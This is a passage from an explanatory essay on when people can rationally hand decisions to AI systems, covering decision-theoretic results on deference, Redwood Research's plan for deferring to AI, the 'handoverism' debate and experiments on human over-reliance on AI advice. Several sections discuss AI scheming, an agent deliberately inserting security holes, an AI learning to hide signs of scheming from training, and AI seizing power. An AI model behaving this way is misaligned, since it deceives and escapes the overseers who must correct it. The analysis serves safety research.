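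An engineer can have total trust in the AI without copying its opinions. If she learns that it is 80% confident the fault is in the database, she should be certain the fault is there, because the AI has that level of confidence only when the fault is in the database. Older theories of deference required her to adopt the expert's probabilities exactly. Dorst and colleagues point out that this is impossible if the expert might be unsure whether its own opinions deserve deference, as sensible experts often are.

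But she needs more than trust in the AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, as Dorst and colleagues show with a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three states is real:

| | Chance of 29 | Chance of −3 | Chance of −13 | Expected payoff of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| Agent, if the first state is real | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.9 |
| Agent, if the second is real | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
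| Agent, if the third is real | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 |

This principal expects the agent to be at least as accurate as she is on every yes-or-no question, by all the standard measures of accuracy. She should still decide for herself, because the agent would accept the bet in every state and she expects the bet to lose money. An AI could therefore beat its overseer on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and she could still lack enough reason to let it make decisions where some mistakes are far worse than others.

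### When the AI's goals may differ

The agents in these examples have the same goals as the principal. Herrmann and colleagues also consider an AI whose goals may differ from hers, and she doesn't know for certain what they are. They prove that she can still value the AI, but only under a very strict condition. For every combination of beliefs and goals the AI might have, if she would prefer one action to another after learning that combination, the AI must prefer it too.

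A single possible disagreement violates this condition. The theorem assumes a wide range of possible actions, including some that make a difference only if the AI has a particular combination of beliefs and goals. If the AI would disagree with the informed principal under that combination, there is a decision problem in which only that case matters, and the principal should not delegate that decision. So it is not rational to delegate every decision to an AI whose goals are only roughly right.

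Handing over one kind of decision is much easier to justify. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Somebody will offer her a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. The AI's forecast will be 60% or 40%, and she considers it badly underconfident. If it gives 60%, she'll be certain of rain, and if it gives 40%, she'll be certain that it will stay dry. The table shows her average gain for several prices:

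| Price of the bet | She decides alone | The AI decides | She hears the forecast, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Letting the AI decide is never worse for a person than deciding alone, and it is better when the price of the bet is between 0.40 and 0.60. But she and the AI would still disagree about some bets. For example, at a price of 0.90, the AI refuses the bet even when its forecast is 60%, although she would accept if she heard that forecast.

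The last column matters for oversight because the theorems compare delegating with deciding without knowing the AI's opinion, and an overseer can usually ask for that opinion first. If the AI answers honestly, a perfect reasoner never loses by asking, because she can always do what the AI would have done. The case for letting an AI decide therefore has to rest on how hard it is to get and use the AI's advice. There may be too many decisions to ask about, or too little time, or the overseer may not understand the advice well enough to improve on it. She would also do better to delegate if she would otherwise overrule good advice out of misplaced confidence.

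In the rain example, the AI and the principal have the same goals and differ only in their beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues use another example to weigh an agent's knowledge against its goals. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. She gains 2 on average by always opening it. Her agent, Bob, knows one of the three values that is *not* in the box, which helps him decide whether to open it. But he also has a private interest, because opening the box gives him a bonus of 4 half the time and a penalty of 3 the other half.

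Bob would earn Alice about 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision. Without his bonus and penalty, he would earn her 2.33, so his knowledge is worth 0.33 to her and his divided loyalty costs her 0.42. If the bonus and penalty were both smaller than 1, he would make the same choices as he would without them, and she should delegate. This helps explain why people sensibly use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, since an adviser's private interest does no harm to a decision when it is too small to change it.

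### Which decisions come up

Delegating can also change which decisions somebody has to make. Herrmann and colleagues call the range of problems and options open to an agent its reach. In their example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to the same three and two others that are worth more. If every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average by acting herself and 1.9 by delegating to Bob. She would still gain by delegating if he charged her less than 1.23 each time.

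Delegating can also turn out worse when the delegate can reach more situations. Suppose Bob's extra access sometimes leads to a sixth situation, as likely as each of the others, in which even the best choice loses 10. His average then falls to about −0.08, although he still decides everything exactly as Alice would. An AI that negotiates contracts automatically could bring a company into high-stakes disputes that its slower human staff would never have entered. An overseer who compared the AI's decisions with the staff's, case by case, would miss this risk.

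### What the theory leaves out

All these results assume that the principal and the agent are Bayesians, meaning each has consistent probabilities and preferences and always maximises expected payoff. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not fit this description. A network may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, or choose differently when someone rewords the question. They reply that if delegating everything requires near-perfect agreement even with a transparent, rational agent, it can only be harder with an opaque one.

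That defence is fair for the discouraging theorem but weak for the encouraging examples. Bob's bonus is harmless only if it stays small, and an AI without stable goals might handle a thousand bets well but behave differently on one that came with unusual instructions. The theory also requires the principal to list the possible states and say what each option would be worth to her in each. The engineer can do this for a database fault, but a manager can't do it for a ten-year research plan whose possible results she hasn't thought of.

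The principal's beliefs may also be wrong. Whether she values an agent depends entirely on her own expectations, so a gullible principal could totally trust an anti-expert. She would be acting rationally given her beliefs, even though she would lose every time.

She can check total trust for quantities she can eventually measure. Suppose the AI predicts how many hours each repair will save. She can collect all the repairs for which it predicted at least 10 hours and see whether they saved at least 10 on average, then do the same for 20 hours, 30 hours and so on. She could also learn by alternating between the AI's decisions and her own. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a principal who did this came to choose the better of the two.

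But they accept that trial and error is less useful when the stakes are high. Suppose delegating a task gains 1 if the AI is honest and loses 1,000 if it is scheming. Delegating is worthwhile only if the chance of scheming is below about 0.1%. A good record on small tasks would be little evidence that the chance is that low. The principal would need the kind of evidence about untested situations that Carlsmith thinks is hard to get.

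### Two kinds of handoff

People who plan for very capable AI distinguish two kinds of handoff. In a *trust handoff*, people put AI systems in a position where they could do great harm if they chose to. In a *decision handoff*, AI systems make the important decisions, even if a human still gives formal approval.

Trust handoffs and decision handoffs already happen on a small scale. A programmer makes a trust handoff by letting an AI agent write most of a program when they would not notice a security hole that the agent had inserted on purpose. If the programmer also accepts every design the agent suggests, they make a decision handoff too. On a large scale, a company would hand over trust but not decisions if it let thousands of copies of an AI run its data centres and design their own successor while its executives still decided every question of strategy.

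A nonprofit's board faces a similar choice when it hires a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and eventually make themselves impossible to fire. Another might be honest and obey every order, but be much more willing to take risks than the board. The board could safely give the second candidate the keys to the building and still be wrong to let them set the organisation's direction.

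In Herrmann and colleagues' terms, a trust handoff gives an AI more power. The AI then faces a new decision about whether to use that power against the people who granted it. It has to get that decision right, but it doesn't have to share their views on everything else. A decision handoff covers many more questions, so small differences in goals matter more.

Critics of the distinction say it treats a matter of degree as a single event. A company's employees could ruin it if they all acted together, and its shareholders spend little time watching them. Yet few people would say the shareholders have "handed off trust", because wages, laws and rivalries make such a conspiracy very unlikely. These critics prefer to ask how many checks remain and whether power lies with one AI or with many competing ones. They also worry that someone might call a handoff inevitable, meaning only that an automated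 economy would collapse if every AI in it rebelled, and then use this to excuse giving one system unchecked power.

Another objection is that it can be hard to tell when people have handed decisions to an AI. A president who personally makes every decision, but knows only what an AI's briefings contain, may have handed over more control than the official record shows.

These are good reasons not to look for the exact date of a handoff. But the distinction is still useful when a developer promises to keep a "human in the loop". That promise covers only decisions, so a company could keep it while its AI systems gained the power to act without human permission.

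### Replacing the researchers first

In one plan for a handoff, human safety researchers would aim only to build AI researchers roughly as capable as themselves. They would then hand these AI systems the problem of making a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) safe. The AI systems would build somewhat better successors, which would do the same.

Supporters of the plan compare the AI researchers with the people they would replace. Human overseers also make mistakes, leak secrets and approve things they haven't read, so removing them could in principle make the work safer. That would require the AI researchers to be at least as skilled as human experts and to behave in real use as well as they did in tests. Supporters offer several arguments that could justify the second claim:

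- **Small steps.** If an AI is not merely pretending to share its developers' goals, its behaviour is unlikely to change suddenly when its tasks become slightly harder. It can test itself on those harder tasks and correct any faults before moving on.
- **Little left to learn.** AI systems might first do the equivalent of several years of research, under human supervision, on whether to hand over. If people check random parts of this work and find it honest, more human research might not change the answer.
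- **Incentives.** Developers could give the AI systems different goals from one another, so that none would gain much by helping another to seize power.

People who cannot tell good safety arguments from bad ones would have difficulty training an AI to produce good ones. Supporters reply that people should judge how an AI changes its mind when it gets new evidence. If it does this as sensibly as the best human researchers, and is not scheming, it should end up with views about as good as theirs would be after much longer thought.

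This reply is reasonable, but it depends largely on people being able to recognise sensible reasoning on subjects where they reason badly themselves, and to rule out scheming. If they find signs of scheming and train the AI to stop showing them, they may only teach it to hide. Supporters suggest using the signs to choose between training methods instead. This is probably safer, but with enough attempts people could still end up choosing the method that hides scheming best.

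An AI could also fail without deceiving anyone. A kind and honest musician put in charge of a country's economy might ruin it, and nobody would conclude that the kindness had been fake. Tests of good behaviour on familiar tasks would not show whether an AI had the judgement to handle unfamiliar ones.

### Deferring to AI in a hurry

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, takes up this last problem. It considers a developer that lets AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. Humans would keep the power to correct the systems and would decide long-term questions of value, such as how people should govern the Earth.

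Redwood Research's case for deferring to AI is that a developer with no time left may have no better option, not that deferring is safe. It argues that as AI improves, developers who refuse to defer will fall further behind competitors who do, and that at some level of capability people will no longer be able to keep AI systems under control anyway. Redwood Research would much prefer to have more time.

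Whether it is rational to hand over decisions to an AI depends as much on the alternatives as on the AI, as some invented figures show. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if a careful developer refuses to hand over, because a reckless rival may get ahead. If the developer hands over now, the rival is no longer a threat, but there is a 15% chance that the developer's own AI is scheming and causes a catastrophe. Handing over is then the better choice, though still far from safe. Now suppose that six more months of work would reduce that chance to 5%, but add a 3% chance that the rival causes a catastrophe in the meantime. Waiting is then better than handing over now, because the total risk falls to about 8%.

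Redwood Research hopes that the first AI systems would only have to be good enough, not perfect, to make their successors wiser and more trustworthy than themselves, and that those successors would do the same. It calls the set of starting points from which this works a "Basin of Good Deference", by analogy with a bowl in which a ball rolls towards the bottom from any point inside.

Whether it is rational to let AI systems build their own successors depends heavily on whether the risk of error shrinks from one generation to the next. Suppose the first AI has a 2% chance of building a successor that goes wrong. If every later generation has the same 2% chance, the chance that the first 20 handovers all succeed is only 67%. If the risk halves each time, that chance rises to about 96%, and adding more generations hardly changes it. Redwood Research is fairly confident that there is some range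 of starting points from which the risk keeps shrinking, but admits that how this works is unclear and that the range may be very hard to reach. The AI systems would have to be good at making later AI trustworthy, which is the kind of work that people cannot check.

It recommends handing over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and, it argues, less likely to scheme. Even systems no cleverer than top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. Making them faster still would save little time if people had already spent months preparing the handoff. The first systems could also decide whether to build more capable ones.

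Redwood Research would judge whether an AI is ready mainly by testing its behaviour, including how well it reasons about confusing questions without clear answers. Redwood considers the judgement of top human experts a reasonable target, although those experts disagree strongly with one another about AI. It guesses that the AI systems might have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks successfully, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside threats.

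This figure is a guess, marked with a question mark in the original, and it applies only if the first AI systems are already good enough. Redwood Research also assumes for most of its argument that somebody has separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make the tests seriously misleading, and it says that avoiding scheming is a large part of the difficulty. If the chance of starting well were 70%, and a bad start always ended in disaster, the overall chance of success would be about 63%.

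The developer also doesn't have to value the AI in the technical sense. It can expect to do better overall by handing decisions over to the AI, even if it would rather have kept some of them. But once it has handed over nearly everything, it can no longer take back individual decisions, so it has to judge the handover as a whole in advance.

### The dispute in late 2026

By autumn 2026, people had begun to call the plan to let AI systems take charge "handoverism", usually as a criticism. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report by the news site Axios that rival executives accused Anthropic of believing that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation, which Mowshowitz found consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Jan Leike, who led the work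 on recursive reward modelling, denied that AI developers silently agree on a handoff. The evaluation group Apollo Research called for companies to report to governments how much of their AI development they have automated.

Some researchers would instead assume that AI systems are hostile and restrict what they can do. Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge with the help of AI monitoring and control, but his proposal also relies partly on trustworthy AI staying ahead of untrustworthy AI. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to impose. Mowshowitz dislikes handoverism too, but he considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligence at all.

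In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even the optimistic visions leave people little room to determine their own future. She describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying and thought nobody could now stop superintelligence. The theory of delegation has no obvious place for this objection, because it evaluates decisions only by their results, regardless of who makes them. A principal who cares about governing herself would have to assign a lower value to delegating, and she might reasonably keep some decisions that she knew an AI would make better.

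The employee's reasoning also depends on there being only two possible outcomes. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a third, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. If governments achieved even part of that delay, a developer would lose its best argument for handing over to an AI it had not had time to test.

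## Do people trust AI to the right degree when they cannot judge its work?

Many people decide several times a day whether to accept an AI's answer. If they tended to accept good answers and reject bad ones, people could oversee AI largely through trust. Researchers began studying whether people do this long before chatbots existed, mostly with pilots, plant operators and others who supervise machines.

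### Too much reliance and too little

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite mistakes people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, as when a pilot stops watching the instruments because the autopilot is on. Disuse is relying on it too little, as when an operator switches off an alarm after too many false ones. John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people avoid both mistakes when their trust matches what the automation can do.

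Researchers now usually call the two mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, is a common cause of over-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that under-reliance gets less study but can do as much harm. For example, a radiologist can miss a bleed by dismissing a tool's correct warning as well as by believing a false all-clear.

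How much people say they trust an AI is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an AI that answered questions about research papers. When the screen showed the evidence for each claim, they reported trusting the AI less but relied on it about as much as before.

### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

To find out whether people rely on the right answers, researchers need to know what those people would have decided alone. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore have each person answer first, see the AI's advice, then answer again.

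Suppose a doctor does this for 100 head scans, saying whether each one shows a bleed. The doctor and the AI tool agree on 60 scans and disagree on 40. There are only two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right in each disagreement:

| | Doctor accepts the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, doctor's first answer wrong (30 scans) | 24 (correct reliance on the AI) | 6 (under-reliance) |
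| Tool wrong, doctor's first answer right (10 scans) | 6 (over-reliance) | 4 (correct self-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues' measure has two parts, one for each row. The doctor accepted 80% of the correct advice and rejected 40% of the incorrect advice.

If the doctor and the tool were both right on 54 of the 60 scans where they agreed, the doctor alone would have scored 64, the tool alone 84, and the two together 82. The tool would have helped the doctor a great deal, but the hospital would have done slightly better using the tool alone.

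The doctor would have done better to accept the tool's advice every time they disagreed, because the tool was right in 75% of those cases. Instead, the doctor accepted it in 75% of them, which looks well calibrated on average but repeats the mistake of the people in Zagzebski's example who bet on the green light 75% of the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two problems that are easy to confuse: following advice too often or too seldom, and failing to tell good advice from bad. If a tool's mistakes look just like its correct answers, nobody can solve the second problem, and the best policy is to follow either the person or the tool, whichever is more accurate overall. A person can beat the tool only if its mistakes follow a pattern that the person can spot.

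Accuracy alone doesn't show which problem a new feature has solved. Suppose the tool starts explaining its advice, and the doctor now accepts it in 28 of the 30 cases where it is correct and 8 of the 10 where it is incorrect. The doctor's total of correct decisions rises from 82 to 84, but the doctor catches half as many of the tool's mistakes.

The method leaves out the scans on which the doctor and the tool agreed, because nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the tool or reached the same answer independently. Those cases matter to an overseer because the doctor and the tool were both wrong on six of them and nobody noticed. The method also assumes that the person's first answer is better than a guess, which it isn't when they cannot judge the work at all.

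### Whether explanations help

Many designers hoped that people would catch an AI's mistakes if it explained its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 100 online workers in each condition. The workers judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose reviews and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. Every assisted worker saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument.

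On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and the two together 89%. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. But on both beer reviews and law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily see most of its mistakes for themselves.

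Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and classed the interventions' effects as positive in seven, negative in five and unclear in six. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led people to accept correct advice more often than explanations without them, but people who saw examples also stood by their own correct answers less often. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. People corrected the AI's wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

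### Reasoning, sources and contradictions

Older AI explanations were mostly highlighted words. Chatbots instead write fluent paragraphs, and some show a long record of apparent reasoning before the answer. Two experiments compared how people use these kinds of support.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 American adults each received eight hard questions with two possible answers. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. The responses included an explanation, three links to real sources, both or neither.

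In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 25 high-school graduates for each condition to judge an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Again, half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

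In the table, someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would have a gap of zero.

| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| | Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |
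| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | +6.2 |
| | The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | +21.0 |
| | A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | +15.0 |
| | An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | +16.0 |
| | Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | +20.8 |

The negative gaps arose because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as better-calibrated trust would. But the improvement was small. People given sources without explanations still accepted over two-thirds of the wrong answers, and their overall accuracy was about 53%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

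Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though more careful people may also have been more likely to click. Checking may be even rarer outside the laboratory. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw one of Google's AI summaries clicked a link to check it. Links that nobody opens can do harm because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim.

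People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation was contradictory (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Only three questions produced such contradictions, and the researchers had not introduced them deliberately, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

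In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their accuracy of 60.4% equalled that of people who saw arguments on both sides. These results are more favorable to displayed reasoning than the study's conclusion, which is that it persuades people whether or not the answer is right. The results for one-sided arguments fit that conclusion better, since those arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones. With 25 people per condition, many of these differences could be due to chance.

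More worryingly, participants judged the model's answers less accurately when they felt they had understood its reasoning. When they found the reasoning helpful, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time but were right in only 56% of those judgements, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful. The explanations they rated most helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer were the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards.

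*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that such displays invite deference. It offers no new experiment to support this, but it cites a study in which some participants said "the model must know something I don't" when an explanation conflicted with known medical facts. The paper recommends discouraging people from asking models for their reasons at all. That seems too strong, because Palod's participants did well with arguments for and against. Carro's human judges also did better after hearing both sides, although Recchia's did not improve significantly.

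### People and AI together

If people could tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice, a person and an AI working together should usually do better than either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to test whether this happens. They expressed differences in performance in units of standard deviations to compare results across tasks, and counted 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium.

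On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, people would be worst at correcting an AI on the tasks where it outperforms them, which is discouraging for the oversight of stronger systems.

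Newer AI shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some errors may remain. Experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. Explanations could produce these gains without helping anyone spot mistakes, because when the AI is the stronger partner, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their scores, as it did for the doctor.

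In the experiments, all mistakes on a task count about equally, but an overseer's main job may be to prevent a rare disaster. An overseer who slightly lowered average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevented one. But the experiments give little reason to assume that people who miss ordinary mistakes will catch a disastrous one.

### When an AI corrects a human adviser

Many people will encounter AI only through a doctor or lawyer who uses it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, where 157 people planned a university timetable with a human adviser whose advice they could not check. In some sessions the adviser missed an invalid course. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI to check the timetable, or an AI flagged the mistake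 automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake, and it made no significant difference whether the AI stepped in by itself or at the adviser's request. Their caution about the AI was reasonable, because each person saw only one session, and one successful catch is weak evidence that an AI is reliable. Still, the result suggests that an organisation cannot expect to win trust in its checking procedure just by letting the public watch it. Advisers who lose trust whenever people see them corrected also have a reason to hide the corrections.

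### Losing the skill to check

Having an AI's help can also make reviewers worse at their job, a loss of skill called deskilling. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the unusual cases, which need the most skill. But people keep their skill by doing the routine work, so the more reliable the machine is, the less practice they have had by the time it fails.

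A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found signs that experienced doctors at four Polish centres became less skilled at spotting growths in the bowel after the centres introduced an AI tool for the task. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the tool. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

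People may also fail to learn the skill. Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on an exam taken without it than students who practised with no AI.

Deskilling makes over-reliance worse, because competence protects people from bad advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes research on skin diagnoses in which experienced physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than laypeople did. A hospital could slow deskilling by having radiologists read some scans before they see the tool's answer. It also needs these first readings to measure whether the radiologists rely on the tool appropriately. This takes time, which will be harder to justify as the tool improves.

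### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that provide these systems must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor how it operates
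- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article names as automation bias
- "correctly interpret" its output
- decide not to use it, or override what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The article requires an overseer to know what a system can and cannot do and what its output means, but it does not require anyone to understand the system's weights. The hospital's safety officer has similar knowledge of the tool that reads scans. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Two people who have both already seen the AI's match may share a bias towards it.

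When the Act passed in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has since changed the Act, but not the wording of this article. The Commission proposed the package partly to give companies more time. On its proposed timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone and would apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

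The second item is the weak point, because telling people about automation bias does not eliminate it. Article 14 also does not explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers catch a system's mistakes. A regulator could still argue that a system is not "effectively" overseen if its overseers rarely catch its mistakes.

Ben Green made a broader objection in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, which they mostly cannot, so the policies do harm as well as failing to help. Promising that a human will check a flawed or controversial algorithm makes it easier to adopt. When it goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the output. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human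 oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments support Green's premise when the AI is better than its overseers and they have to catch its mistakes one at a time. They provide less evidence about other kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from handover, in which a person takes control when a system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If a failure is obvious, a stop button can be useful even to someone who could not have found the underlying fault. Human review also gives people harmed by a decision someone to complain to. Neither point answers Green's charge that promising human oversight can get a system approved when it should have been rejected. His remedy, like the one proposed by the legal scholar Johann Laux, depends more on institutions than on the alertness of individual overseers.

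### Information that improves calibration

Information about an answer can help someone decide how much to trust it only if the information would probably have been different had the answer been wrong. Goldman applied this test to a second expert's agreement. A language model's fluency mostly fails the test, because the model usually writes about as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

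Contradictions in an AI's explanation can help people judge its answer. In Kim and colleagues' materials, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. A reader who noticed a contradiction could therefore be fairly sure that the answer was wrong. Finding none was much weaker evidence that the answer was right, raising the chance from 50% to only 57%. Better models will presumably contradict themselves less often, so finding no contradiction will tell readers even less.

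Sources and opposing arguments can also help people trust AI to the right degree, but only if people can check them and make the effort to do so. Designers can require more effort, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that such measures may reduce over-reliance but demand more work from users.

A confidence score requires much less of people, and the workers in Bansal's study did better with one than they or the AI did alone. But the AI's raw scores were unreliable. The researchers had to adjust them using reviews whose correct labels they already knew, so that a score of 90% would mean the AI was right about 90% of the time. The score was useful because it reflected how often the AI had been right at each level of confidence. When a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", the number may not be based on any such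 record.

When people cannot judge an AI's work, records of its accuracy on each kind of case look like the best basis for trust, because people can use them without assessing individual answers. A hospital that knows its tool is weak on children's scans can send those scans straight to a radiologist instead of relying on someone to notice the tool's mistakes. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory and does not prove that dividing the work caused the better results. Someone still has to compile the records and report them honestly, and most users will never be able to check that this was done.

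## Can institutions vouch for AI systems that the public cannot inspect?

Airline passengers have much the same problem as these users. They can't see an aircraft's maintenance records, and most wouldn't understand them if they could. They board anyway because a regulator has certified the aircraft and licensed its pilots, and because the airline knows it faces heavy penalties if it breaks the rules.

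### How accountability works without full transparency

Licensing stops people from operating until they have shown they are competent. Auditors examine an organisation's records, and inspectors look at the thing itself, often without warning. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, and a regulator can punish rule-breaking even when it has harmed nobody. The public doesn't have to see what the auditors and inspectors see, but somebody has to see it, understand it and be able to act on it.

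Inspectors don't have to look at everything either, because large penalties can make up for rare inspections and, to some extent, for poor ones. Suppose an airline saves £10,000 whenever it skips a maintenance check, and inspectors examine one check in 50 at random. If they catch every skipped check they examine, a fine above £500,000 makes skipping checks unprofitable on average. If they catch only half, the fine must be above £1 million.

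Penalties work less well when the possible harm is enormous. A company worth £10 billion that risks causing £1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1% of that damage, so the threat of lawsuits will not make it careful enough. Penalties also can't make a company fix a fault that nobody knows how to find. For these dangers, advance licensing and inspection matter more than liability.

The penalty also has to fall on someone who could have prevented the harm. In February 2026 the legal scholar Johann Laux discussed this on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, citing Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. After two Boeing aircraft crashed, people at first blamed the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down. The American regulator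 had also let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, so even aviation's institutions can fail.

### Regulation as the ground of public trust

In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Bran Knowles and John Richards argue that the public distrusts AI largely because the institutions that should guarantee its trustworthiness are underdeveloped. Most people never assess a particular AI system, and often don't know that they are dealing with one. They trust or distrust AI in general, much as they trust or distrust banking, so explaining each system to them would do little good. Knowles and Richards think detailed documentation should still be written, but for auditors and regulators, who can understand it and punish a company for what they find. The public needs to see that the rules exist and that somebody enforces them.

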